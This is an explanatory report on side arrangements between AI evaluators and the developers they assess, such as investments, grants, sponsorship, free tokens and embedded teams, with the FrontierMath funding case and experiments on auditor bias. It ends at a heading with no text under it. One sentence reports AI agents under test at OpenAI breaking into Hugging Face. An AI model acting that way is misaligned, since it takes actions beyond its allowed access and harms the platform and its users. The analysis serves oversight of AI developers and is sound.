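# Limits on investments, gifts and sponsorships that AI evaluators accept from the developers they assess

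## What is a side arrangement between an AI evaluator and a developer?

An AI evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models it did not build, or checks the developer's claims about their safety. A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains models and sells their use. The two normally sign an evaluation contract, which covers what the evaluator will examine, what it may see and what, if anything, it will be paid. A side arrangement is anything of value that passes between the evaluator and the developer, or between their staff, outside that contract. Examples include an investment in the evaluator, a research grant, a sponsored conference, free computing for an unrelated project, and shares in the developer owned by the person running the tests.

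People consult outside evaluations because they would rather not take the developer's word. An evaluation is less useful to them if the evaluator has its own reasons to please the developer, so some evaluators refuse certain side arrangements outright.

### What evaluators do, and who they are

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models or of the organisations that operate them. It reserves "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. In practice, evaluators measure how much programming an AI agent can do unaided, review whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or check whether the developer's monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent.

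Some of this work produces numbers, but the conclusions rest on judgement. METR (2026), the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had drawn on a survey about use of its model. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and faulted the survey's sample size, framing and the granularity of its questions. A more obliging reviewer could have called the same survey weak but suggestive, and few outside readers could have objected.

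Developers also test their own models, with better access than any outsider, but the US telecommunications agency NTIA observed in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that organisations evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than external evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, also says that outsiders can confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and supplement a developer's expertise.

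The specialist organisations are few and small. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and describes the field as mostly non-profit. METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, plus some public money. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, charges for its evaluations. Large companies have also entered the field. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, evaluates models for Anthropic. Evaluators also include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Ten governments and blocs belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which works on common methods. An evaluator's legal form affects which side arrangements can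 arise, because a company can sell shares to a developer or do other business with it, while a non-profit has no shares to sell but can take donations.

AI evaluation matters much more than it did a few years ago. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before releasing their models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and the political pressure that followed brought evaluators into developers' offices. Anthropic's chief executive promised in September to embed outside evaluators in the company, OpenAI's chief executive endorsed the idea, and the leading American developers signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to external auditors or evaluators. Legislators have also begun to require audits. Companies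 are investing to meet this demand. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

### Why the developer has to agree

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments still rely on public products and public information. These sources leave out many risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, often long before its public release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures and controls as much as on the model.

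An evaluator studying these needs things that only the developer has. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list, which includes intermediate versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible. Developers usually grant this access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues add that a developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result.

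Anthropic's agreements from the autumn of 2026 set detailed limits on what evaluators can access and publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers conduct narrower investigations and need approval to publish.

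OpenAI's terms are tighter in places. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

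An evaluator that wants inside access depends on the developer before any money changes hands. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews, and an organisation that has made itself unwelcome may not be invited back. A ban on gifts and investments does not reduce this dependence, but it can stop the evaluator from becoming financially dependent as well.

### Fee, access and everything else

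The fee is what the developer pays for the evaluation. Fee arrangements differ a great deal. Apollo asks for a fair market price, while METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic also said pooled or government funding would be better.

Access is whatever the evaluator needs to do the agreed work, such as a login, free queries to the model under test, or a desk in a secure room. It can be worth a lot of money, but an evaluator that uses it only for the evaluation doesn't gain financially from it.

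Everything else of value is a side arrangement, whether money or in-kind support (goods and services such as travel, office space or computing credits). A rough test for a doubtful item is whether the evaluation could still go ahead as agreed without it. For example, the evaluation could go ahead without the developer's sponsorship of the evaluator's annual conference, but not without the login.

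The same item can be access in one use and in-kind support in another. Developers normally charge for the use of their models by the token, a short fragment of text. METR takes no funding from AI companies but does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from them, which it uses for "evaluations, research, and engineering". The tokens are access when METR uses them to test a developer's model, but they are closer to in-kind support when it uses them for its own research or software, since it would otherwise have to buy them or do without. METR discloses the tokens, and nothing suggests that they have softened its reports. Still, an evaluator that takes no money from developers can come to rely on them for something that would be expensive to replace.

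The money Accenture receives for evaluating Anthropic's models is a fee. But the two companies already had a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That group is unrelated to the evaluation, so it is a side arrangement, and it may be worth more to Accenture than the evaluation work. The planned investment of $1 billion from each company is harder to classify. Any part of Anthropic's share that pays for finished tests is a fee, but any part that went into building up Accenture's wider business would not be.

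On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum, a group of evaluators founded in December 2025, had earlier issued AEF-1, the first standard for third-party AI evaluations. More than 100 signatories asked that frontier developers neither own nor govern the organisations they embed, nor have "other significant commercial business" with them. They also ruled out any reward that depends on the findings. A joint business group seems to be the sort of arrangement the signatories had in mind, unless "significant" is read narrowly.

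### Two kinds of independence, two kinds of interest

This problem is usually called a conflict of interest. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, defines it in *Conflicts of interest* as a situation in which another role or relationship impairs a person's judgement, could impair it, or appears to others to impair it. The last part deliberately covers people who have done nothing wrong.

Independence in fact means that the judgement is unbiased. A teacher who marks her own son's exam has independence in fact if she gives him the grade a stranger would have given. Independence in appearance means that an informed outsider would believe the judgement to be unbiased. The teacher cannot achieve this by marking honestly, because the other parents cannot tell whether she was biased. The school can achieve it by sending the exam to an examiner in another town who has never heard of the boy.

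Assessors in other fields try to protect both their independence and the appearance of it. The Open Government Partnership, whose reviewers report on how governments keep their promises of openness, wants its independence to be "both substantive and perceived" (*IRM Conflict of Interest Policy*, 2023). Appearance probably matters more for AI evaluators than for most reviewers, because the deeper their access, the more of their evidence stays confidential. Readers who cannot check that evidence have to decide whether to trust the people who saw it.

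Financial interests can also be direct or indirect. A building inspector who owns shares in a construction firm has a direct interest in it. If his pension fund owns the shares, along with those of several hundred other companies, his interest is indirect. He still gains when the firm does well, but very little, and he may not know that he holds the interest. The *Financial Conflict of Interest (FCOI) Policy* of ETR, a US non-profit, lists both kinds together, from consulting fees and stock options to mutual funds and retirement funds. ETR's staff must also disclose the holdings of their spouses and dependent children.

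A list that wide would cover many people in AI evaluation. Anyone with an ordinary index fund probably owns a small share of Alphabet, which develops AI models through Google. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating", which most readers would take to mean a direct stake. If a rule doesn't specify whether fund holdings count, each employee has to guess.

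### A published refusal

Apollo Research set out a limit on side arrangements in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (November 2025). It says that, outside its evaluation contracts, it does not accept "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organisations for which it runs, or expects to run, evaluations. Under the same policy, Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer.

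Apollo can refuse grants and investments and still charge a fee because the fee pays for a defined piece of work, and Apollo takes no job in which the pay depends on the result. A grant or an investment isn't tied to specific work, so the developer can give more or less for its own reasons. An investor also gains a lasting stake in the evaluator's business.

Fees still carry a risk, because an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to please the developer. Apollo says that evaluators should receive a fair price for their work, at least until the field has better ways of paying them, but should take nothing else from the developers they assess.

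The policy's phrase "expect to run" also covers assessments that nobody has agreed to yet but that Apollo has reason to think it will carry out. If a developer invested in an evaluator in the spring and hired it in the autumn, it would have made no side payment during the evaluation, but it would already be one of the evaluator's backers when testing began.

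## Which side arrangements could bend an evaluator's judgement, and how?

Apollo's policy names grants and investments, but a developer can tie itself to an evaluator in several other ways, and each works differently. The harm a tie could do depends on which decisions are left to the evaluator's judgement.

An evaluator chooses the tests, decides how much effort to put into them, interprets the results, words the conclusion, and decides what to publish and when. A model's score depends on how hard the evaluator tries. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that measures AI progress, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 repeatedly on a set of very hard mathematics problems. The model typically solved 29% of them in a single run, but solved 46% at least once over 32 runs, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). Both figures are correct, so an evaluator with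 a motive to slant its report could emphasise whichever one suited it.

A developer wants a high score on a mathematics test it plans to advertise, but a low score on a test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. An evaluator can produce a low score by stopping early, and its report would still truthfully say that the model had failed the tasks. A tired evaluator who would welcome a low score may stop a day sooner than one who wouldn't.

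### Shares in the developer

If an evaluator's employee owns shares in the developer, a favourable report that raises the share price makes that employee richer. The developer doesn't have to offer anything, and may not know about the shares.

Side arrangements can bend an evaluator's judgement without anyone planning it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that evaluators are likely to recruit some of their technical staff from AI companies. These recruits usually cannot cash out their equity until some time has passed, so they might want to get rid of their shares and be unable to. Koivula and Tlaie also mention bonuses linked to a developer's financial performance, which would have much the same effect as the shares.

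Most reports probably have little effect on the value of a very large company. The risk is greater with a finding that could delay a major release or alarm a regulator. A lead author who holds shares has a reason to interpret doubtful evidence in the developer's favour, soften the conclusion, or delay the report until they have sold. A junior engineer with shares has less say over the wording but can still affect how thoroughly the team tests.

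An evaluator may also own shares in AI companies. According to Epoch AI's *Funders* page, the institute invests part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio, so that any gains would give it more to spend in the situations where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it means that an organisation measuring AI progress gains a little when investors become more optimistic about AI. A single benchmark score would hardly move such a portfolio, and nothing suggests that the holdings have affected Epoch's results. A large holding in one developer would be much more worrying.

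### A developer's investment in the evaluator

When a developer buys shares in an evaluator, the developer profits if the evaluator does well. The evaluator doesn't automatically profit when the developer's models do well, but it may hope the developer will invest again, and the developer may get a board seat, inside information or a say in strategy. This influence mainly affects large decisions, such as which tests to build and which results to publish. It is also hard to undo, because buying back shares is harder than turning down next year's grant.

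Meta's investment in Scale AI is the largest documented example. Scale mainly labelled the data that AI models learn from, and its customers included Google and OpenAI. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company. Fortune (2025) put the price at $14.3 billion, which valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) gave a round figure of $15 billion in cash and reported that the stake carried no voting rights.

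Scale also ranked competing developers' models on its SEAL leaderboards, using private test questions and controlling the whole process. After the deal, a developer of such models owned nearly half of Scale.

Without votes, Meta had limited power as a shareholder, but it had another connection to Scale's management. Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead a new AI team at Meta and kept his seat on Scale's board, according to International Business Times' *Meta Invests $14.3B For 49% Stake In Scale AI*. A person in charge of improving Meta's models was therefore also helping to oversee a company that ranked models. Scale said it would remain independent. It also said the agreement would substantially expand its commercial relationship with Meta, which gave Scale more to lose if Meta became unhappy.

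Some of Scale's customers were uneasy. TechRepublic's *$14B Meta Investment in Scale AI Boosts Plans for Superintelligence Lab* relays a Forbes report that OpenAI had begun cutting back its work with Scale months earlier, though Scale denied any change in OpenAI's spending. The chief executive of Mercor, a competitor with an interest in saying so, reported a surge in demand from clients leaving Scale. These customers were probably more concerned about their own secrets than about the leaderboards, because a company that labels a developer's data learns a good deal about what the developer is trying to teach its models.

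It is unclear whether Meta's deal with Scale affected the rankings. Scale had a serious conflict of interest, but there is no evidence here that it inflated the scores of Meta's models. The scores are also hard to check because the questions are private, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests and compare results.

An outright purchase would go further, making the evaluator part of the developer. Its reports on the developer's models would then be self-assessments, whatever name appeared on them, and readers could suspect it of judging competitors' models too harshly.

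### Selling the developer something else

Scale had a conflict of interest long before Meta invested, because it sold training data to companies whose models it ranked. Bansal and Maini argued in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2024) that such a business has an incentive to design tests that show off its clients' strengths. A client that ranks well is more likely to buy again, and its ranking may also help advertise the data.

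Results could be biased even when everyone behaves honestly. Suppose the same people write a model's training examples and later grade its tests. The model learns their preferences about what a good answer looks like, so they grade its answers favorably.

Bansal and Maini simulated this with two imaginary companies, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the staff of one and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the staff of the other. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. Both copies then answered 805 new queries, and both judges chose the better response in each pair.

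As judges, GPT-4o and Claude each favoured the copy trained on its own answers, GPT-4o in 407 of 803 recorded verdicts and Claude in 489. Changing the judge therefore shifted 93 verdicts, or about 12% of the total.

The blog post gives the two judges separate bias scores, 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both scores come from the same 93 verdicts divided by different totals. The gap therefore doesn't reflect a real difference between the judges, although the post suggests it might. The experiment also can't show how much of the shift came from either judge, since one of the trained copies may simply have been better. Because it used AI judges in place of human graders, the result shows that the mechanism is plausible but not that Scale's rankings were biased. If the mechanism does occur in practice, it acts when the evaluator grades and interprets results, and an instruction to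 be impartial wouldn't remove it.

Consulting and joint ventures can bend an evaluator's judgement by making it afraid of losing business. Koivula and Tlaie recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic raises the same concern, though nobody has shown that it has affected an evaluation. The people who run the tests may know little about such business, but the senior managers who approve the final report know a lot about it, so the pressure would affect the report's wording and publication.

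### Grants that the developer can renew

Losing an unrestricted grant can hurt an evaluator more than losing a fee, as a worked example with invented figures shows. The grant can still seem less likely to sway the evaluator, because it pays for no particular work.

Suppose that an evaluator carries out one evaluation a year for a developer. It charges $400,000 and spends $350,000 on staff and computing. The developer has an 80% chance of hiring it again after a favourable report and a 50% chance after an adverse one. If the evaluator loses the contract, it can move its staff to other projects, so it loses only the $50,000 margin. The adverse finding therefore costs it, on average:

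(0.80 − 0.50) × $50,000 = $15,000

Now suppose that the developer also gives the evaluator a grant of $600,000 a year, with the same chances of renewal. The evaluator has built its budget around the grant, and no cost disappears when the grant does. The adverse finding now costs it:

$15,000 + (0.80 − 0.50) × $600,000 = $195,000

That is thirteen times as much, and it could give the evaluator a financial reason to soften its report. If softening a report carried a 5% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the evaluator $2 million in other contracts and donations, the expected cost of softening would be $100,000. That is more than the $15,000 the evaluator would save with only the fee at stake, but less than the $195,000 it would save with the grant.

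The result depends heavily on staff being able to move to other work. If they would sit idle on full pay, losing the contract would cost the whole $400,000 fee. The expected loss would then be $120,000 without the grant and $300,000 with it. Softening would be slightly profitable even for an evaluator that took only fees, so a small evaluator with one big client has a conflict of interest even without a grant. Koivula and Tlaie list over-reliance on regular contracts from a single company among their concerns.

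Few directors would make this calculation, and many would resign before softening a report for money, but a director who has to meet the payroll knows roughly what each funder contributes. The pressure would mostly affect wording and publication, which directors control, and perhaps the choice of risks to study.

The payment schedule matters too. If the developer pays three years of funding upfront and cannot take it back, the evaluator has no funding to lose until renewal approaches. A grant from a funder that trains no models avoids the problem. Epoch, which generally lists paid engagements above $30,000, lists a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch may want to please Coefficient Giving, but the funder has no model on Epoch's leaderboard for Epoch to favour.

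### Sponsorship, and what happened with FrontierMath

A sponsor can influence the particular project it pays for, such as a conference, a prize or a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing models), as well as the people who run it. A conference sponsor might keep an awkward topic off the programme, and a prize sponsor can shape what sort of research wins. In both cases, the organisers also want the money again next year. A benchmark sponsor can affect the choice of tests, which affects every later result on that benchmark.

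Epoch AI released the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. A typical problem takes a research mathematician several hours, and the hardest take days. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark, and OpenAI provided the money and some technical expertise.

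Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later made the terms public. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It received the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a hold-out set, reserved for independent checks. Epoch could test any company's model on the benchmark and publish the scores, but it could not share the problems with anyone else, including OpenAI's competitors, without OpenAI's written permission.

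The mathematicians knew much less than this. A complaint posted on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, made the matter public. It reported that contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to discuss the problems by email or use common online tools for them, in case the problems leaked. Many did not know that OpenAI was paying. According to the post, most of them probably expected the answers to stay private and only Epoch to run the benchmark.

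The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its model o3, with a claimed score of about 25% on the benchmark, and a fifth version of the paper thanked OpenAI for its support. The acknowledgement did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the answers.

Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied under the LessWrong post, "We made a mistake." He said Epoch should have negotiated harder over its contract, which had barred it from revealing the funder, or the funder's access to the data, until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians, but not all, that an AI lab was paying, and had not named the lab. It later said the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why the public didn't know, but not why so many contributors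 weren't told that an AI company was paying.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several readers wanted that agreement in writing, and one contributor doubted that anyone could check compliance either way. Others worried more that OpenAI, which had the problems and answers, could test one experimental model after another and keep whatever changes raised the score. A competitor that had to ask Epoch for each result could do this far less often. Some contributors may also have joined to help the world notice dangerous progress, and would not have wanted to help a developer make that progress.

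#### Did OpenAI's access inflate its scores?

When OpenAI announced the 25% score, nobody outside the company had verified it. Epoch's lead mathematician said so publicly, though he added that he believed the score. In April 2025 Epoch published its own test of the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. Crouse (2025) reported the discrepancy in *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and had perhaps tested on a different selection of problems. Epoch was willing to publish a number that embarrassed its sponsor, although the gap does not show that OpenAI cheated.

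The hold-out set allows a better check, because if OpenAI had trained on the answers it held, its models should do better on those problems than on the ones whose answers Epoch kept back. Epoch has published this comparison for three later OpenAI models, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 is a smaller, harder set that OpenAI commissioned afterwards.

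| Model and problem set | Solved, where OpenAI has the answers | Solved, where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, the models did worse on the problems OpenAI could see, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. Epoch concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was no evidence of over-fitting, that is, of the model being tuned to the particular problems OpenAI holds. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did ten percentage points better where OpenAI had the answers, but Epoch reports that neither this difference nor the model's difference on Tier 4 is statistically significant.

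This is reassuring up to a point. Epoch had held back the answers to only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3, so chance could plausibly explain any gap below roughly 15 points, and a modest advantage could go unnoticed. The held-out problems in Tier 4 may also be easier than the rest, which would hide an advantage there. The comparison also cannot detect the use that worried the LessWrong readers most. If OpenAI used the problems to choose between experimental models, the chosen models would probably be better at this kind of mathematics in general, including the held-out problems.

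FrontierMath had a documented conflict of interest, but none of its scores has been shown to be false. OpenAI did influence disclosure, since the public learned who had paid only when OpenAI gave permission. That alone justifies some of the contributors' anger, because they could not weigh a conflict they didn't know about.

#### What Epoch changed

Epoch AI promised to disclose industry funding and data access to the public, and to contributors before they take part. It now states on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch also says that before taking on a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

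Epoch AI set up its next mathematics benchmark differently. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that no mathematician has yet solved, each with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution works. A grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences paid for the pilot, and Epoch alone owns the benchmark. In its *FrontierMath* announcement, Epoch commits to selling access to the verifiers on uniform terms, with no exclusive deals. Competitors can now buy the same access as OpenAI, which they couldn't before, but OpenAI was still the only buyer as of July 2026, as Epoch acknowledges on its *About FrontierMath* page.

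OpenAI still pays Epoch for other work, including a "FrontierMath Data Audit" on Epoch's list of paid work for 2026. In June of that year, Epoch released a corrected version of the benchmark that fixed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch has also done paid evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. Working for several competing developers creates more nominal conflicts of interest, but it probably makes Epoch less afraid of losing any one of them.

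### Free services

In-kind support, unlike cash, can lead an evaluator to put more effort into testing one developer's model, because free use of that model makes it cheaper to test than the others. For example, Epoch ran GPT-5 32 times with computing credits supplied by OpenAI. The same comparison included a single run of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which also solved 29% of the problems. Anyone who looked only at the final totals, 46% for GPT-5 and 29% for Deep Think, would think GPT-5 was much better, though most or all of the difference may come from the extra attempts.

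Epoch did nothing improper. It thanked OpenAI for the credits, printed the number of runs beside each total, and was not trying to rank the models. Google offered no automated access to Deep Think around that time, so someone had to enter the problems by hand, and free credits would not have helped. But another evaluator could easily leave out the number of runs. The free tokens METR receives could create the same imbalance if only some developers gave them.

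Free credits improve a safety test because they let the evaluator make more attempts, which gives a dangerous ability more chances to appear. A developer that wanted the test to find nothing would therefore give few credits. Credits for unrelated projects don't improve the test, and the evaluator has the same reason to fear losing them as it has to fear losing a grant.

### Evaluators inside the developer's office

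Embedded evaluators, such as METR's team at Anthropic, receive desks and laptops from their hosts as part of their access. Hosts also offer them free lunches, social events and company trips, which are not part of that access and which an evaluator could pay for itself or decline.

Daily contact with a developer's staff may matter more than the lunches. An evaluator who has spent months beside the developer's engineers will probably come to like some of them, and may find it harder to write that their monitoring system doesn't work. The most likely effect is that the evaluator gives them the benefit of the doubt when interpreting findings. But working in the building also has a real benefit, because evaluators hear things there that are never written down. Nobody has yet shown that an embedded evaluation produced a biased result, though the arrangement is very new.

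In a framework published in June 2026, Anthropic proposed that developers of the most capable models be required to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, The Decoder reported. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Taken literally, "no financial ties" would exclude any evaluator that the developer pays. If the phrase allows for the fee, it must refer to side arrangements, and someone will have to decide whether it covers free credits and lunches.

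### Gifts, travel and future jobs

A personal gift goes to an individual, so it may never appear in the evaluator's accounts. A good dinner or a paid trip to a conference creates a feeling of obligation, even though the recipient gains nothing further from a favourable finding and the developer has no contract to enforce. Researchers have tested experimentally how much small gifts sway people who are sure they cannot be influenced. In an evaluation, a sense of obligation would matter most where one person's judgement decides something, such as whether to call a weakness "serious" or "moderate". A gift could also lead a junior tester to make less effort, for example by not pursuing an odd result.

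Travel is harder to classify than dinner. A flight to San Francisco is part of the evaluation if the only secure room for a test is there, but a flight to a resort, provided by the developer so that the evaluator can speak on a panel, is not. A developer that wants to pay for necessary travel can do so through the evaluation contract, where the evaluator's managers will see the payment.

A job offer can be worth far more than any of these. Koivula and Tlaie warn about assessors who later join companies they have evaluated, as regulators sometimes join firms they used to oversee. The developer doesn't have to promise anything, because everyone in a small field knows who is hiring and roughly what they pay. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer may avoid antagonizing developers. But developers presumably want to hire people who find real problems, so the same ambition could make someone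 test more thoroughly.

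## Is there evidence that such ties change judgements?

Experiments on students, auditors and members of the public have shown that gifts and client relationships can bias judgement, but no study appears to have measured whether a financial tie to a developer changes the result of an AI evaluation. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that much of the knowledge needed to design independent evaluators does not yet exist.

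### What researchers have measured in AI

AI researchers have mostly counted financial ties without testing their effects. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. It describes the consequences of these conflicts for research as "yet to be determined". *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry funded 0.6% of papers at leading AI conferences in 1998 and 9% in 2022. Neither figure measures whether the findings favoured the funder.

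The closest thing to a test is a computer simulation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which language models play developers, funders and a regulator. In one version, the evaluator becomes a company that earns money from the developers it scores. Developers can pay to submit several versions of a model and keep the best score, and paying developers learn early roughly how a new benchmark will weigh different skills. In two runs with paid submissions, the gap between a model's published score and how well it satisfied its users grew by 0.011 and 0.008, when typical scores were around 0.7.

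This is weak evidence about real evaluators. The researchers wrote the paid advantages into the simulation's rules, so the rise in scores isn't surprising. The simulated evaluator also never has to interpret an ambiguous result. Two runs can suggest the direction of an effect but not its size. Dave and colleagues treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses. They also sketch a study of benchmark sponsorship, with FrontierMath as the real example, but have not run it.

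Bias is hard to measure in real evaluations because a researcher has to know what the evaluator would have concluded without the tie, and two evaluators rarely examine the same model with the same access. A researcher could instead give several evaluators identical test results and tell half of them that the developer had hired them. Psychologists have already run a very similar experiment with accountants.

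### Auditors and the client who hired them

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) recruited 139 professional auditors, with an average of five years' experience, from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a company had bought a losing football team for $200 million and wanted to record $212 million of "goodwill", an asset representing the part of the price not explained by the team's other assets and debts.

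The researchers told half of the auditors that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that an outside investor had hired them to examine the same company. Each auditor judged five cases. Those told they worked for the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those told they worked for the investor. If the client had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

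The auditors also had to work out the correct figures themselves. Those working for the company gave somewhat more favourable figures, but the paper reports the difference as statistically insignificant (p = 0.081). The test statistic printed beside it implies a p-value of about 0.046, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint. The averages in the paper fit 0.081 better.

This experiment is the closest match to an AI evaluation because the participants were professionals judging ambiguous cases, much like the survey evidence that METR had to judge in Anthropic's risk report. The researchers assigned the clients at random, so the company's auditors were not simply more lenient to begin with. The tie was also very weak, since the auditors never met the imaginary client and nobody paid them more for a favourable answer.

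Some of the eight points may also reflect a difference between the two jobs. An auditor hired by a company has to decide whether its accounts comply with the rules, while an investor's adviser may reasonably be stricter, because the investor could lose money. The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's too strict. The effect might have been larger among auditors under less suspicion. These participants had good reason to be on their guard, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice.

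The tie in this experiment was the job, so it resembles the evaluation contract more than a side arrangement. An evaluator that charges developers nothing for evaluations would have the same kind of client relationship if it consulted for them or entered a joint venture with them.

### Rewarding people for an unbiased answer

An auditor might approve doubtful accounts while knowing that they are doubtful. To find out whether people believe their own biased judgements, Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment with 112 people recruited through newspaper advertisements and university flyers. The participants worked in groups of four, as the buyer of a company, its seller, and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information. The buyer and seller valued the company, the agents advised them in a report that both sides could read, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

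Each agent also gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value, knowing that it should be impartial and that they would earn an extra $3 if it fell within $3 million of a figure set by a panel of experts. The panel, eight professors of accounting and finance, had valued the company at $14 million. The sellers' agents privately put it at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

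The agents knew their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these effects would explain only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

#### Did money make the bias worse?

The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a fixed $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million by which the final price favoured their side, which resembles owning shares in a developer. The rest received $3 and a chance to earn up to $10 in future business from the person they had advised, which resembles a grant that the developer can renew.

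The method of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates. Agents on a fixed fee gained nothing from a high or low price, but their estimates were also biased. The researchers concluded that working for one side influenced private beliefs more than money did.

That makes it hard to justify a ban on shareholdings with this experiment, but it doesn't show that money is harmless. The experiment had fewer than 20 agents on average for each method of payment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sums were also tiny, whereas an evaluator's shares in a developer might be worth as much as a house.

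Money did seem to change what the agents said publicly. Only 17% of those hoping for future business endorsed their client's valuation without changes, compared with about half of the others. Most of their proposed changes moved the figure further in the client's favour. About 56% of agents hoping for future business told the client to ask for more, against 28% of those on a fixed fee (calculated by combining the published percentages). The groups were small, and this was not misconduct, since an agent is supposed to help a client bargain. But an evaluator's report is also a public statement, and a renewable grant could affect its wording even if the evaluator's private opinion stayed the same.

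#### Getting to know the client

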